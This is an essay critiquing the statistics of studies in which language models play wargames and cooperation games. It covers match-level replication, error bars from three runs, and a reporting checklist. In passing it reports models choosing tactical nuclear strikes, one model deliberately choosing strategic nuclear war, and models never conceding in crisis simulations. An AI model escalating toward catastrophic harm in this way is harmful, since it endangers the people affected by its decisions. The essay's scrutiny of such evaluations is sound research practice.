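| Nuclear strikes rarely make opponents back down | Strikes | 4 in 28 |
| Conditional threats usually fail | Threats | 77 of 285 followed by de-escalation |

The game-level claims at least use the right unit of analysis, the game, so a reader can test them. If every game were a coin toss, a given model would finish with a record at least as lopsided as 8–4 about 39% of the time, so "a clear performance hierarchy" is too strong. The aggressor won 10 of 18 games, one more than an even split, and the 95% interval for its win rate runs from 34% to 75%.

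In the most striking result, Claude won all 6 of its games against other models when there was no deadline, and 2 of 6 when there was one. Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would distribute the same wins at least this unevenly. Of the 924 ways to choose which six of the twelve games had no deadline, 28 make all six of those games wins, and another 28 make all six games with a deadline wins. The p-value is therefore 56/924, or 0.06. GPT-5.2's reversal happens to give the same p-value, but it does not separately confirm the result, because Claude and GPT-5.2 played six of these games against each other.

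GPT-5.2's escalation is stronger evidence of a deadline effect than its wins are. It used tactical nuclear weapons in all 8 games with a deadline but in only 1 of the 5 games without one (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.007), counting its game against itself once. This makes sense because a model chooses its own actions, while winning also depends on the opponent.

Another problem, which Payne mentions in a footnote, is that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios could explain the change. Three scenarios had no deadline and four had one. For a general claim about deadlines, the scenario is the replicate, and seven scenarios can be divided into groups of three and four in only 35 ways. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/35, or 0.057, however strong the results are.

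The turn-level claims are harder to assess. GPT-5.2's forecasting record contains about 280 predictions, 80 of them from its single 40-turn game against itself. GPT-5.2 also made 241 of the 285 conditional threats, so the finding that threats usually fail mostly describes GPT-5.2's threats. Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's nuclear strikes were more effective than the other models' because 2 of 7 led the opponent to de-escalate, compared with 2 of 21 for Claude and Gemini together. Even if all 28 strikes were independent, p would be 0.25. The main text gives the rate of de-escalation after nuclear use as 18%, but the appendix gives 14%.

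GPT-5.2 looks the most dangerous by the share of games that reached strategic nuclear war, at 14%, followed by Gemini at 7% and Claude at 0%. But both of GPT-5.2's cases were accidents, in which the program replaced the model's less extreme choice with strategic nuclear war. Only Gemini chose strategic nuclear war, and it did so once. Claude threatened strategic strikes in 10 of its 14 appearances, and an accidental escalation of two steps would have turned any of those threats into nuclear war, so its 0% partly reflects luck.

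Payne describes Claude's restraint as a "bright red line". Claude never crossed that line in 13 games, which leaves an upper bound of 21% on the chance of crossing it in a game. Counting its roughly 190 choices instead gives an upper bound of 1.6% per turn, which may be falsely reassuring.

The same arithmetic can also produce a false alarm. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, which Payne calls "somewhat alarming". The upper bound on the concession rate is about 0.5% if each choice counts as one observation, but 13% if each game does, or 21% for any one model. The prompts matter too. In the alliance scenario, for instance, the model reads that it will lose its allies if it backs down. A model that refuses to concede under those instructions may be following the story it was given, and might concede under a different one.

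### Error bars from three runs

The graphs in Liu and colleagues' study show each average with a band of one standard deviation on either side, based on three runs. Runs are the right level of analysis because each is a complete match, but readers can easily mistake the bands for confidence intervals. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval would be about 2.5 times as wide as the band, extending 4.30 standard errors on either side of the average.

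The paper illustrates its main finding with two examples. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell from 92.1% ± 1.8 to 20.6% ± 15.1. Welch's test gives p ≈ 0.014, and the lower confidence limit for the drop is about 35 points, so the effect is large even when analysed by run. Llama-4-Scout's drop in the Public Goods Game was 36.8 points, but the run-level p-value is 0.12 and the confidence interval extends from a rise of 23 points to a drop of 96. If every run lasted 500 rounds, a test that treated all the players' choices as independent would put the same drop at 39 standard errors.

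The general claim is better supported than the second example. Cooperation was lower with eighty visible rounds than with two in all 18 combinations of model and game that the authors classify as affected. Averaged over the four games, it was lower for all seven models. If longer histories had no systematic effect, all seven models would move in the same direction only 1.6% of the time. However, the count of 18 out of 28 does not show how large the effect is, because it gives equal weight to Mistral's 3-point drop in the Trust Game and GPT-OSS-20B's 71-point drop.

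Three runs can also agree by chance. In the main results, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 5.2% ± 0.4 of the time in the Public Goods Game with eighty rounds visible. A later appendix table gives 21.2% ± 22.3 for what appears to be the same setting. Two runs near 5% and one near 53% would produce the appendix figures. If that is what happened, the standard deviation in the main results was small because a less common outcome didn't occur in any of those three runs, and the estimate looked more precise than it was.

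Liu and colleagues handled this better in another part of the study, where they trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning and tested it in all four games. In the Traveler's Dilemma, where two players each claim an amount and the lower claim earns a bonus, cooperation with eighty visible rounds rose from 16.6% to 95.9%. With five, twenty and forty visible rounds, however, 12% to 25% of runs still collapsed. They reported eight runs for those settings and disclosed the collapses. If one run in eight collapses, a sample of three runs will include no collapses 67% of the time, so a near-perfect average from three runs can't rule out collapses at that rate.

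Choosing examples by effect size also distorts the results. The effect of step-by-step reasoning on cooperation was measured, for each model, in the game where reasoning lowered cooperation most. For Gemma-3-12B this was the Traveler's Dilemma, where reasoning lowered cooperation by 64.7 points. But in the Public Goods Game, reasoning raised Gemma's cooperation from 0% to 53%. Averaged over all four games, Gemma cooperated 50.0% of the time without reasoning and 49.5% with it.

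### One match per condition

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* compared five small open models with people who had played the same game for 100 rounds. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when their partners changed. Microsoft's Phi showed the opposite pattern, cooperating 28.0% of the time with a fixed partner and 50.0% when its partners changed. The paper reports no statistical tests because the data did not meet the assumptions of the tests considered.

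Each model appears to have played only one match per condition, and no statistical test can make up for that. A permutation test with two matches has two possible assignments, both equally extreme, so p is always 1. If Phi's choices were independent, the 22-point difference would be 3.3 standard errors. But the fixed-partner prompt included the history, so an early defection could have shaped the rest of that match, and a second match might have gone quite differently. The paper suggests independent repeats as future work.

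The changing-partner and fixed-partner conditions may need different treatment. With changing partners, the prompt left out the history with any particular opponent. If it contained no history at all, the 100 choices are separate draws under one prompt, which justifies a round-level interval for Phi of 40% to 60%. A round-level interval can't be justified this way for the fixed-partner match.

The paper also finds that people varied more than most of the models. But the human figures combine differences between more than 90 people with changes over time, while each model's figures reflect only changes within a single match. A model that always cooperated in one match and always defected in the next would look perfectly consistent in each match.

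Some conclusions don't depend on treating rounds as independent. For example, all five models cooperated more than people did when partners changed. If models were equally likely to cooperate more or less than people, this would happen by chance 1 time in 32, so it is weak evidence about open models in general.

### Do large effects need statistics?

A researcher might object that all this matters only for borderline results, since a drop from 92% to 21% is obvious without a p-value. This is partly right. If ten matches under one condition all end in cooperation and ten under another all collapse, a test adds little to a plot of the twenty results. A single case can also be enough to show that something can happen. Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war once, which proves that it can make that choice in this simulation.

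A large difference in rounds may come from very few matches. In the running example, the difference is 20 points, but version B had only two more collapsed matches than version A. Gemini's one case in 13 games is likewise little evidence of how often the behavior occurs, since the exact 95% interval runs from 0.2% to 36%.

Large effects from small experiments are also likely to be exaggerated. In the earlier plan, there were 29 matches per condition, the true difference was 10 points and the standard error was 8.4. A result is then significant only if the observed difference exceeds about 16 points, so every significant result in the right direction overstates the true difference by more than half. If researchers publish mainly the striking results, readers will see mostly overestimates.

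A plot with one dot per match takes little effort to make and addresses most of the objection, because it shows whether a large difference comes from all the matches or from two of them.

### What to report

Huynh and colleagues' study of collective risk, which counted games and reported an effect that shrank on repetition, already follows much of this list.

1. State the unit of replication and the number of matches per condition, next to the number of rounds.
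2. Give the match length or the chance of continuing, what the agents knew about the ending, and how much history they saw.
3. Name the main measure and say whether you chose it before seeing the data.
4. Report differences in percentage points, with a 95% interval that treats whole matches as independent. Say what any figure after a ± sign means.
5. Show the result of every match.
6. Report how often agents defect first, separately from how often they defect overall.
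7. If you give a standardised effect, give the standard deviation you divided by and the match length.
8. For an event that never occurred, give the number of matches and the upper bound per match.
9. Separate the actions that agents chose from accidents, unreadable answers and moves that the program substituted. Report failed matches.
10. List every model, prompt and measure you tried, and say which examples you picked because they were extreme.
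11. Publish the moves in order, so that others can redo the analysis.

### Questions for a reader who has only the paper

- **How many matches are there?** If the paper gives only rounds, divide by the match length. A rate from 2,000 rounds may come from 20 matches, or from one.
- **Could one match change the conclusion?** Recalculate the difference as if one match had gone the other way. With 20-round matches and ten per condition, one complete collapse moves the defection rate by 10 points.
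- **What do the error bars show?** If they are standard deviations from three runs, multiply them by 2.5 to get a rough 95% interval. If they shrink as matches get longer, they may come from counting rounds.
- **What happened after the first defection?** If agents rarely recover, a large gap in overall rates may reflect a small difference in how often they slip.
- **Does "never" refer to rounds or matches?** Divide 3 by the number of matches to get an approximate upper bound. For fewer than about ten matches the exact formula gives a noticeably lower figure, but the bound will be too high to reassure anyone.
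- **Do the conditions differ in anything else?** Deadlines, scenarios, prompts and opponents often change together, and more matches of the same kind won't separate them.
- **Do the numbers agree with each other?** Compare the main text with the appendix. Two different results for the same setting may be the only sign of how much the matches vary.
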